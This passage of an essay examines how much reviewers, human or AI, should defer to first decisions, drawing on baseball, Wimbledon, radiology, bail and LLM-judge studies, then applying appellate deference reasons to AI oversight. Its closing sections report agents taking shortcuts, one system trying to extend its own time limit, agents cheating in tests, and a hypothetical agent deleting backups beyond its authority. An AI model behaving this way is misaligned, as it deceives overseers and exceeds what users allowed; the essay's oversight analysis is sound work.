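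The effects of individual reversals are somewhat easier to study because the reversals happened at different times. After the machine changed a ball to a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game, mainly at the edge where the mistake had occurred. After it changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

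If reversals taught umpires where the boundary was, we might expect the improvement to last longer. A brief adjustment looks more like an effort to avoid repeating an embarrassing mistake. But umpires see corrections only for calls that players challenge, which gives them only a few unusual pitches to learn from.

Review did coincide with one apparent improvement in fairness. Before 2026, umpires tended to help batters who had been selected for several All-Star teams by calling a smaller zone for them, and that advantage narrowed. Umpires still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls, although the official zone is the same for both.

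Umpires may also respond to who is able to challenge them. According to Almog and colleagues, *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 paper by Constantine Michopoulos and colleagues, shows that umpires' thresholds shift within games when the pressure from challenges is uneven. If so, a team with no challenges left could lose close initial calls it would otherwise have won. Razzball, however, attributed the extra wrong calls against such teams to their inability to challenge, not to any bias in the umpires. Both explanations could be right if umpires make the same number of mistakes but more of them favor the team that can still challenge.

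### When umpires get the answer from the machine

Under challenge review, an umpire makes each call before learning what the machine measured. In fully automated games, the umpire hears the machine's call and announces it. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied what happened to minor-league umpires who worked fully automated games and then had to go back to calling pitches themselves.

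Two leagues introduced the machine at different times, and umpires moved between leagues. So Cho could compare umpires who had used it with others who never had, across more than 62,000 major- and minor-league games from 2017 to 2023. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points while umpires had the machine's help. After they lost it, their accuracy fell to 2.0 points below its original level, roughly the difference between an average umpire and one in the bottom 5 percent.

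In their first game without the machine, umpires who had used it for a full season were 3.6 points less accurate than before they started using it. The drop had shrunk to about 1 point by the end of the following season. The most skilled umpires lost 4.7 points on average, while the decline among less skilled ones was small enough to be due to chance.

Lack of practice explains only part of this. The minor leagues canceled their 2020 season because of the pandemic, and umpires who missed that year were 0.8 points less accurate in their first month back. Cho suggests the machine may also have reduced umpires' incentive to keep up their skills. Other skills suffered too. When umpires who had used the machine worked at first base, where they judge whether a runner has beaten the ball, replay officials overturned their calls more often.

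Challenge review should do less damage because umpires still have to judge every pitch. In the first season, the sharpness of umpires' boundaries stayed close to its trend, which is consistent with this, but one season is too short to be sure. Cho's results matter most to an organization that automates its first decisions and expects people to take over when the machine fails. Those people may be worse at the job than they were before it was automated, and the best of them may have lost the most skill.

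### Wimbledon without line judges

Tennis has since gone from reviewing line calls to automating them. Wimbledon (2024) announced that electronic calls would replace its line judges' calls from 2025. The tournament also ended the player challenges it had allowed since 2007. Crowley (2025) reported that Wimbledon had cut its line judges from 300 to 80, and that those 80 would assist the chair umpires and step in if the system failed.

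The electronic line-calling system failed on Centre Court in the first week of July 2025, in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia and Sonay Kartal of Britain. With the first set tied at 4–4, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball well beyond the baseline and the system did not call it out. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and an automated voice called "stop, stop".

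The umpire, Nico Helwerth, telephoned the organizers. Television replays showed that the ball was out, according to Newswav's *Wimbledon takes action after ‘human error’ causes Electronic Line Calling to malfunction*, but he ordered the players to replay the point because Hawk-Eye had not tracked the ball. Lethbridge Herald's *Wimbledon call is wrong because the electronic system wasn’t on* (2025) explains that the tournament had abolished its replay procedure along with the line judges. Pavlyuchenkova lost the replayed point and then the game. She won the match, but complained that the umpire had taken the game away from her and suggested that he had favored the local player.

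An operator had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court. The tournament's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said it had been off for three points, according to Lethbridge Herald's *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025). The organizers apologized to both players and said the umpire had followed the established process.

That process left Helwerth with no line judge's call to fall back on and no official replay to consult. Replaying the point is a reasonable remedy when nobody knows where the ball landed, but here it took away a point that Pavlyuchenkova had clearly won. Under the old system, a line judge would probably have called the ball out, and if not, Pavlyuchenkova could have challenged the call.

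The 80 remaining assistants could help only if someone noticed the failure. The electronic system announces balls that are out and normally stays silent when they are in. It is also silent when an operator has switched it off, so the failure looked like a series of correct decisions until a ball landed so far out that a player stopped.

Wimbledon responded by removing operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder* quotes the club as saying that the error "cannot now be repeated". The change deals with that cause, but a broken camera or a lost connection could also keep the system from making a call. If the system sent the umpire a signal each time it tracked a ball, a missing signal would reveal those failures too. Letting the umpire use video when the signal was missing would have given Pavlyuchenkova her point.

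## Whether the reviewer should see the first decision and its reasons

Hawk-Eye measures where a tennis ball landed without any information about the official's call, so the call can't influence the measurement. But a person or a language model reviewing a social media post or an X-ray may see the case differently if they know what somebody else decided.

The reviewer has to know the first decision to give it the weight it deserves as evidence. But knowing it can pull the reviewer's own judgment toward it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They typically guessed 25 percent if the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 percent if it had stopped at 65.

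Unlike a random anchor, a moderator's decision is evidence. If the moderator is right nine times in ten, the decision should often move the reviewer a long way. Moving is a mistake only if the reviewer goes further than the moderator's record justifies or counts the same evidence twice. Suppose half of all posts break the rule, and a slogan in one post makes the reviewer 70 percent sure that it does. If the moderator was also 70 percent sure because of the same slogan, learning this should leave the reviewer at 70 percent. A reviewer who treats the two opinions as independent will move to 84 percent.

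### Four procedures

In *blind review*, the reviewer receives the post and the rule but not the moderator's decision, and records a probability that the post broke the rule. Software then compares this probability with the moderator's decision. If they disagree, it can combine them using the Bayesian formula given earlier, or send the post to a third party. Many European breast-screening programs similarly have two radiologists read each mammogram and settle disagreements through a third reader or a discussion, though programs differ on whether the second radiologist knows the first one's opinion.

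Blind review lets the company control exactly how much the moderator's decision counts. Its main drawback is that the reviewer may never learn what the moderator knew. The company can reduce this problem by giving the reviewer the facts the moderator relied on, such as the user's earlier posts, but not the moderator's conclusion.

If users can appeal only removals, the reviewer can infer that a moderator removed every post in the queue. To keep the review blind, the company would have to mix in posts that moderators left up. The mix can also affect accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 pictures of galaxies that a model had passed to them. People who received mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who received a balanced set. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt their correct answers.

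The company could also ask the reviewer for a provisional judgment, then reveal the moderator's decision and ask for a final answer. The reviewer can still learn from the moderator, and the company can see how much the decision changed each answer. But people can become attached to their first answer. As described earlier, this seems to have happened to many of the doctors in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analyzed.

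The company could instead show the decision from the start but withhold the moderator's reasons. The reviewer can then take the moderator's record into account without being misled by a persuasive but mistaken explanation. However, the reviewer can't tell whether the moderator noticed something new or relied on the same slogan, so it may easily count the slogan twice as evidence.

Showing both the decision and the reasons helps with this problem. If the moderator wrote that the user had praised the group three times that month, the reviewer has a new fact to check. If the moderator mentioned only the slogan, the reviewer knows the decision adds little. But the reviewer may check whether the explanation makes sense instead of examining the post, and so miss whatever the moderator missed.

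### Radiologists and a second opinion

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well experts combine an AI system's opinion with their own. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI system's predictions, and some with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average assessment of five experienced chest specialists.

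The AI system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the system's, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI system did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

The predictions helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the system was unsure. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would not have become less accurate in those cases. To find out what they were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to their estimates:

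log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds, without the AI system's help, that a condition is present. "AI evidence" is the factor by which the system's prediction should multiply those odds. For a radiologist who combined the two correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and the AI evidence would include only what the prediction added to the radiologist's own reading.

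In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the AI evidence was calculated without accounting for any overlap with the radiologist's own reading. An AI prediction that would triple the odds if it were independent evidence raised them by only about a third. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as if they were independent of their own reading.

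Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in five has a certain condition, and a white patch on the X-ray makes the radiologist fairly sure that this patient has it. The AI system gives a 40 percent chance. If it usually gives 80 percent when such a patch really is the condition, the 40 percent should make the radiologist less sure. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would instead take it as support, because it is twice the base rate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the overlap led in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments, and radiologists became less accurate in these cases when they saw the prediction.

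Making an independent judgment first doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes. The estimates of *b* and *d* come from two groups of radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI system. One group, of 35, always read each patient without it first. The other, of 33, read each patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. This supports blind review when the reviewers are people, because software can combine two separate opinions without the mistakes the radiologists made when using the predictions. The case would be weaker if radiologists learned to use the predictions better with practice.

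Radiologists' behavior does change with practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced AI software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

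A second opinion might make people more cautious about accepting the first. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) asked people recruited online to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative while they could see an AI model's answer. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants, some people also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who did accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The effects were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model.

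In a third experiment, 336 participants could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who used this option accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the model. An extra opinion seems to help more when people ask for it because they are in doubt than when they receive one every time.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

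People may also follow an earlier decision or recommendation because it protects them if something goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, which judges made in a few minutes over the phone. Court officers could tell them whether an algorithm rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk". The risk ratings did not change.

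Using about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013, Albright compared defendants covered by the recommendation with high-risk defendants, who were not. Release without money bail rose by about 50 percent for the covered group. But the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation by itself increased such releases by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

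Judges who already knew the rating learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame they would face for a mistake. If a released defendant committed another crime, the judge could point to the law. Judges may also have felt they should do what the legislature wanted. Albright's current abstract for the paper refers more generally to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could cover both explanations.

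Elections provide more evidence that judges respond to the risk of blame. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing reelection were, just before the vote, much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed.

A person who reviews a colleague's decision may face similar pressure to uphold it, since they can be blamed more for wrongly reversing it than for leaving a mistake in place. A blind reviewer can't choose to uphold the decision to avoid blame, because they don't know what it was.

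Blind review makes the reviewer's judgment independent, but a company shouldn't assume that this judgment is better than the decision under review. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that 90 percent of bail judges who could overrule an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, even though they had information it did not use. The company still has to decide how much weight to give the reviewer's opinion.

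### Language models that know the earlier verdict

An earlier verdict can influence a language model's judgment. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the pass mark of 4. The table shows how this extra information changed the models' scores and the share of texts they passed.

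| Model | Change in average score | Change in share passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The effect varied too much among the eight models to predict how a new one will behave, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The effect also depended on the task, with scores falling by only 0.05 on average for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

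In a closer look at how GPT-4.1 reviewed one piece of creative writing, a previous score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as a score of 3.9. A reviewer weighing the score as evidence should have reacted much more strongly to the 1.0. GPT-4.1 may have responded mainly to the fact that an earlier reviewer had failed the text, or to the attempt number that came with the score.

A second experiment was closer to an appeal. A small model, Llama 3 8B, had sorted 441 business messages into three categories, including "compliant" and "prohibited", and was right about half the time. GPT-4.1 then re-examined the 222 messages that the small model had got wrong. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when the prompt omitted the earlier label, but only 11.3 percent when the prompt included it. For the 219 messages that the small model had got right, the researchers put a false label in the prompt, and GPT-4.1's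 accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 gave the labels too much weight. A classifier that chooses the right one of three categories half the time still provides some evidence. A reviewer that gave its labels the right weight would also miss more of the classifier's errors than one that didn't see the labels, but it would make up for this by getting more cases right when the label was correct. The experiment included no correct labels, so it couldn't measure that benefit.

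Kapetanovic and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier information. With the 219 messages, this prevented the overall loss of accuracy. But when GPT-4.1 scored a text, the instruction did not reduce the effect of the earlier information, and asking the model to reason step by step made the effect larger. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is more reliable than telling a model to disregard it.

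An earlier verdict may have the most influence in close cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Temkit in which positive or negative judgments earlier in a conversation shifted the later judgments of 12 language models. The shift was largest on items the models were unsure about, which are also the cases where a standard of review matters most.

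### Reasons and authors

Some evidence suggests that language models can accept another model's reasoning too readily. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critic models reviewed another model's answers to abstract puzzles and programming problems. In 85 to 100 percent of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had adopted the other model's framing of the problem. For example, a critic might confirm that an answer followed the rule the other model proposed, without checking whether that rule fitted the puzzle. These figures cover only reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, so they don't show how often a critic would have caught the mistake if it had seen the answer without the reasoning.

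The kind of explanation may also matter. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether models could spot steps that the researchers had altered in a chain of reasoning. The altered steps that OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted were more likely to contain procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while those it caught were more likely to contain concrete mathematics that it could check. A company could therefore ask its moderators to record specific facts, such as the date of an earlier post, instead of general statements such as "clearly supportive".

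Telling the reviewer who made the first decision can also have a large effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Germani and Spitale in which language models' agreement with a text dropped from 95 to 15 percent when the stated source changed. If the company has measured each moderator's accuracy, it can put that figure into the Bayesian formula and leave names and job titles out of the prompt.

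Hiding the author's identity may not prevent bias when one model reviews another, because the reviewer might still respond to a familiar style. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite several studies in which models favored their own output or that of related models.

Models are not always lenient when they review their own answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers rejected 35 percent of the correct ones. It found more errors than any other reviewer in the experiment, but its reviews did not significantly improve accuracy. The only significant improvement came from a reviewer from a different model family, which found fewer errors.

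Self-review did little damage because the model usually repeated a correct answer even after wrongly rejecting it. It did so in 15 of 18 cases and switched to a wrong answer in the other three. If it had changed all 18 answers, its accuracy would have been lower than with no review. A company that tests a reviewer whose advice is optional could therefore get much worse results when it makes the reviewer's decisions binding.

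### Models that look for faults

Asking a model to look for mistakes can make it defer too little. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models and found that they often judged that correct code failed its requirements. More detailed instructions could make this worse. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that when models reviewed code that describes computer hardware, they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change, although step-by-step reasoning had not protected GPT-4.1 from anchoring.

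*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, and for most of them fewer than 10 percent of objections were clearly false. Although this seems more encouraging, it isn't directly comparable with the studies of code, which measured how often reviewers rejected correct work. GPT-5.5, for example, made 131 objections to 15 machine-learning papers, and 12 of those objections (9 percent) were clearly false. If each one concerned a different paper, 12 of the 15 papers would have received a false objection. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable, and even the best systems' were false 30 percent of the time in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

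A company that wants an accurate second judgment should therefore ask the reviewer whether the post breaks the rule, rather than what the moderator got wrong. It should also include correct decisions when it tests the reviewer, because a reviewer that reverses every decision would get a perfect score on a test containing only mistakes.

### Testing with opposite decisions

Suppose the company tells a language model to uphold a moderator's decision unless it is "clearly wrong". The model may have moved its estimate toward the decision before it applies this instruction, in which case the company gets more deference than it wanted. If the model tends to find faults, the company gets less. The model may also apply "clearly" inconsistently across cases. Nobody can predict the net effect from the wording, but the company can measure it.

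The company can test whether the first decision influences the reviewer by giving it the same post in three separate sessions, with prompts that are identical except for what they include about that decision. The company leaves the decision out of the first prompt, states in the second that a moderator removed the post, and states in the third that a moderator left it up. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the company should repeat each version. Any consistent difference must then come from the stated decision. This test is much easier to run with language models than with radiologists, because a model with no stored memory retains nothing from an earlier session.

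In the case of the quoted slogan, the reviewer alone gave a 40 percent chance that the post broke the rule. By the earlier formula, with moderators who are right nine times in ten, this should rise to 86 percent when the reviewer learns that a moderator removed the post, and fall to 7 percent if the moderator left it up. Suppose the reviewer actually gives 55 and 30 percent. The company can work out how accurate the reviewer is treating the moderator as being, using:

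*a* / (1 − *a*) = √(odds after "removed" / odds after "left up")

The moderator's implied accuracy, *a*, is 63 percent. The reviewer is giving the decision far too little weight. If it had given 95 and 2 percent, the implied accuracy would be 97 percent, which is too high.

These figures assume, as before, that accuracy is the same on both kinds of post and that errors are independent. The company can set a target without those assumptions from past cases with known answers. It could take posts that moderators really removed and that the reviewer, without seeing that decision, rated about 40 percent likely to break the rule, then count how many did break it. If 60 percent did, the reviewer should raise its estimate to about 60 percent when it is shown that a moderator removed such a post.

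The company should also run the test with and without its instruction to defer, asking each time for both a probability and a ruling. An instruction to reverse only when the reviewer is 70 percent sure of a mistake should change some rulings but leave the probabilities the same. If the probabilities move toward the moderator's decision, the model has treated the instruction as evidence about the post, and it will defer twice, once when it estimates the probability and again when it applies the 70 percent threshold.

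To test how reasons affect the reviewer, the company can write an equally confident explanation for each of the two decisions, then replace the facts in each explanation with vague assertions. If the vague versions influence the reviewer just as much, the reviewer is responding to the confident tone, and the company should withhold explanations or reduce them to facts that the reviewer can check.

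If the reviewer gives the moderator's decision the wrong weight and better instructions don't help, the company can hide the decision and its reasons from the reviewer and use software to combine the reviewer's estimate with the decision. Where the two disagree, a new session could read the moderator's reasons and list any facts the first session didn't have. The company could check those facts and add them to the file for another blind review, so that the reviewer learns what the moderator knew without seeing what the moderator decided.

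## Which reasons for deference hold in AI oversight

Measuring how closely a company's automated reviewer follows first decisions doesn't show whether it should follow them. Appeal courts have five reasons for deferring on the facts. Better evidence and greater skill make a finding more likely to be right, while cost, finality and authority are reasons to keep it even if it is wrong. These reasons apply differently when an AI system makes the first decision, reviews it or does both.

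| Reason to defer | AI reviews a person | A person reviews AI | AI reviews AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | Holds if the person knows things that aren't in the file | Often holds, but fails if the affected person adds new facts | Depends on what the designers show the reviewer |
| Skill | Holds if tests on similar cases support it | Holds if tests on similar cases support it | Varies widely between models |
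| Cost of repeating the work | Mostly fails | Limits how many cases people can check | Mostly fails |
| Finality | Holds only after people have relied on the decision | Holds only after people have relied on the decision | Usually fails, because review comes before the action |
| Authority | Holds for choices the organization left to the person | Reverses where the law gives a person the power to override | Belongs to the user, not the agent |

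### Access to evidence

People who make first decisions often know things that never reach an automated reviewer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested the value of such knowledge at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets the discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can then lower the price further, and their changes accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices. But managers choose the same discount for all countries, while the algorithm can vary it by country.

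The researchers used a forecast to rank the managers' changes by the profit margin each would gain or lose compared with the algorithm's price. In their first experiment, they took the worse half, about 125,000 product-country combinations, and blocked the changes for a random selection of them without the managers' knowledge. Over 15 days, blocking raised prices by 30 percent, cut sales by 65 percent and increased profit by 237 percent. The profit increase was so large partly because many of these products would have lost money at the managers' prices.

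A second experiment, covering about 650,000 products, blocked every change in the treated group for 13 days and did not increase profit. Blocking the better-ranked half of the changes reduced profit. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, though that could be due to chance.

Blocking every change amounts to de novo review, since the algorithm's price always replaces the manager's. Zalando did better than this with a reviewer that let managers' decisions stand unless there were good grounds to expect a loss, probably because managers knew about trends missing from the algorithm's data. However, two weeks may be too short to capture the cost of unsold clothes, and clearing surplus stock is one reason managers cut prices. The forecast also builds on the company's existing pricing tools, so it may miss the same trends as the algorithm.

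An AI system may have more information than the person reviewing it. Meta (2026) describes an account takeover that its AI system prevented after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change would have looked harmless to a person. A reviewer who sees only the edited profile should therefore give the system's decision a lot of weight.

But Meta could also show the reviewer the login records. Organizations can usually copy the data their software used, unlike a witness's manner, which an appeal judge can't recover from a transcript. If the reviewer lacks that data, supplying it is better than telling the reviewer to defer.

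The affected person may also supply facts that the system never had. PANELFIT, a European research project, reports EU data protection guidance that the reviewer should assess all relevant data, including anything the person adds. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan because of an unpaid debt, and the applicant shows that she paid it last week. The refusal is then no evidence that she still owes the money, however accurate the system is on average.

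For AI agents, the designers decide what the reviewer sees. An agent that asks to delete a folder may have spent an hour confirming that nobody uses it. A reviewer that sees only the request must either trust the agent or block the request. The designers can also show the reviewer the agent's records, but they may want to leave out its explanation, since models that review another model's reasoning can adopt its mistakes.

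The final result is rarely enough for a reviewer to judge an agent's work. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork with a team that tests coding agents on computational biology tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to have completed a task, but a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A reviewer without a record of the agent's steps would have been deferring to an answer whose origin it couldn't check.

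### Skill

Courts assume that trial judges are good at finding facts because they do it regularly. An organization can test whether the same is true of software, but only if it measures the right thing.

Meta says that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. If the same were true of the posts people appeal, human reviewers should rarely reverse the system. But the tests covered one kind of content, and appealed posts are probably harder to judge than average.

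Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. A reviewer needs to know what share of removals were wrong. This figure is little help, because most of the content it counts was never at risk of removal. If Meta removed 1 percent of all content, up to a tenth of its removals could have been mistakes.

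The same page mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. Suppose 10 percent of removals are normally wrong. If wrong removals double and correct ones stay the same, 18 percent are wrong. A reviewer that still relied on the usual figure would defer too much. A tired moderator might also make twice as many mistakes, but only in the cases that moderator handles, while a bug can affect a whole platform at once.

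Aswad and colleagues want Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. These results would help reviewers as well as the public, because a system might deserve a lot of deference on English-language scams but very little on slang from a civil war.

Sometimes the AI system is so much more skilled that a person can't check its answer. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumors from patterns of pixels that no doctor can see. A doctor who looks at the same scan can't offer a useful second opinion and should not change the finding. The doctor can still notice that the scan belongs to the wrong patient, or order a biopsy, which would provide new evidence.

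A reviewer less skilled than the first decision maker can still catch its mistakes if checking is easier than doing. A small model that couldn't have written a program can run the program's tests. If a test fails, the reviewer should not defer merely because a stronger model wrote the code. The reviewer's doubts about the program's overall design deserve much less confidence.

### The cost of repeating the work

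An automated reviewer can read each case from the beginning for very little money. This greatly weakens the Supreme Court's argument in *Anderson* that a second full examination wastes effort. Reversals may still be expensive, because somebody has to notify users or undo work, but that cost doesn't depend on how thoroughly the reviewer examined the case.

The time it takes to review decisions is still a serious problem for human reviewers. If people spent one minute on each of Meta's 100 million daily enforcement attempts, they would need about 1.7 million hours a day. Agents raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

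This is a reason to choose carefully which decisions people check. As in appeal courts, it is a much weaker reason for them to defer to a decision once they have checked it.

### Finality

Treating a decision as final protects people who have relied on it. If review happens before the decision takes effect, nobody has relied on it yet. Meta announced in January 2025 that language models would give a second opinion on some content before the company took enforcement action. OpenAI's Auto-review also rules on a coding agent's request before the agent acts. In both systems, the reviewer should give the first decision only the weight it has as evidence.

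Finality matters more once people have made plans based on a decision. Suppose an automated system approves a mortgage and the buyer signs a contract for a house. Withdrawing the approval a month later could cost the buyer far more than an immediate refusal would have. Reversing a wrongful refusal, however, would usually do little harm to anyone. Finality is therefore a stronger reason to defer to favorable decisions than to unfavorable ones. Patashnik similarly argued that football fans mind losing a favorable call more than never having had it.

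### Authority

An AI system has only the authority that people give it. When a person reviews the system's decision, the law may give that person the stronger claim to decide. The usual argument for deferring to whoever decided first would then favor the reviewer instead.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect people. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, organizations may make such decisions only with the person's explicit consent, when a contract requires them, or when a law authorizes them. Where an organization relies on consent or a contract, Article 22, in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the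 decision.

The guidance that PANELFIT reports adds that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision. But these rules don't establish how wrong a decision must appear before the reviewer changes it. Lyons and colleagues note that guidance on the GDPR seems to require an internal review without specifying how to conduct it. In the submissions they studied, submitters generally wanted the same processes for contesting algorithmic decisions as for human ones. That doesn't settle the threshold, because review of human decisions ranges from de novo review to near-total deference.

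Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed revising it as part of a plan to simplify EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from national governments that appeared to drop the revision (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed on their position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

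*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act also gives people power over high-risk AI systems. It requires a design that lets the people in charge disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any situation, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists start dates of December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Under the original schedule, all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, refers to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

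Article 14 gives people the power to override an AI system but doesn't require them to do so whenever they disagree with it. An organization could apparently instruct them to follow the system unless it is clearly wrong. That would be sensible if the system were much more accurate than they were, because its output would be good evidence, which they shouldn't ignore just because they have the authority to decide.

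When AI reviews people's decisions, their authority can be a reason to defer to them on choices that have no single right answer. If Zalando's managers are allowed to choose between clearing stock quickly and waiting for a better price, an automated reviewer shouldn't block a discount merely because it would have waited. It could still block a discount that defeats the manager's own purpose.

With agents, the authority belongs to the user. Passi and Singh emphasize that users delegate discretion to an agent along with the task, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal. A reviewer should therefore not overturn the agent's choice between two suitable software libraries, just as appeal courts let a trial judge decide how long lawyers may question a witness. But an agent can't enlarge its own authority. If a user asks it to tidy a folder and it decides to delete the backups, the reviewer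 has to check whether the user authorized that, even if the agent is confident that nobody will miss them.

### How AI systems differ from judges and referees

Developers often train AI systems using ratings from people or other models. This rewards output that looks right, even when it isn't. A judge may also write persuasively, but judges don't go through thousands of rounds of training to win a reviewer's approval.

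If an agent is good at making its actions look right, a reviewer's failure to find a fault is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose one action in ten is wrong, and the reviewer passes 90 percent of the right actions and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 2 percent of the passed actions are then wrong. If training makes wrong actions more convincing, so that 70 percent of them pass, the figure rises to about 8 percent. The reviewer should then rely more on evidence that the agent did not produce, such as tests that another system runs.

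Passi and Singh give an example from Sakana AI's system for automating scientific research. When some experiments took longer than the developers allowed, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only a finished experiment would have had no reason to object.

Unlike an appeal judge, an automated reviewer may be a copy of the first decision maker. An appeal judge may have attended the same law school as the trial judge, but will have had a different career. If OpenAI's two Codex agents misunderstand an instruction in the same way, the reviewer will confidently approve the mistake.

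Adding more reviewers that are copies of the same model may not help much. Suppose the model misreads a certain kind of instruction 10 percent of the time. An agent and two reviewers that made mistakes independently would all misread it in one case in a thousand, while three copies that always responded alike would all misread it in one case in ten. Real copies probably fall between these extremes, because a model's answers vary and a reviewer has different instructions from the agent. An organization can reduce shared errors further by using a reviewer from another model family or giving the reviewer different evidence.

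AI systems also vary too much in reliability for a single standard of review to suit them all. The security startup Gray Swan (2026) reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that AI agents cheated in 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model.

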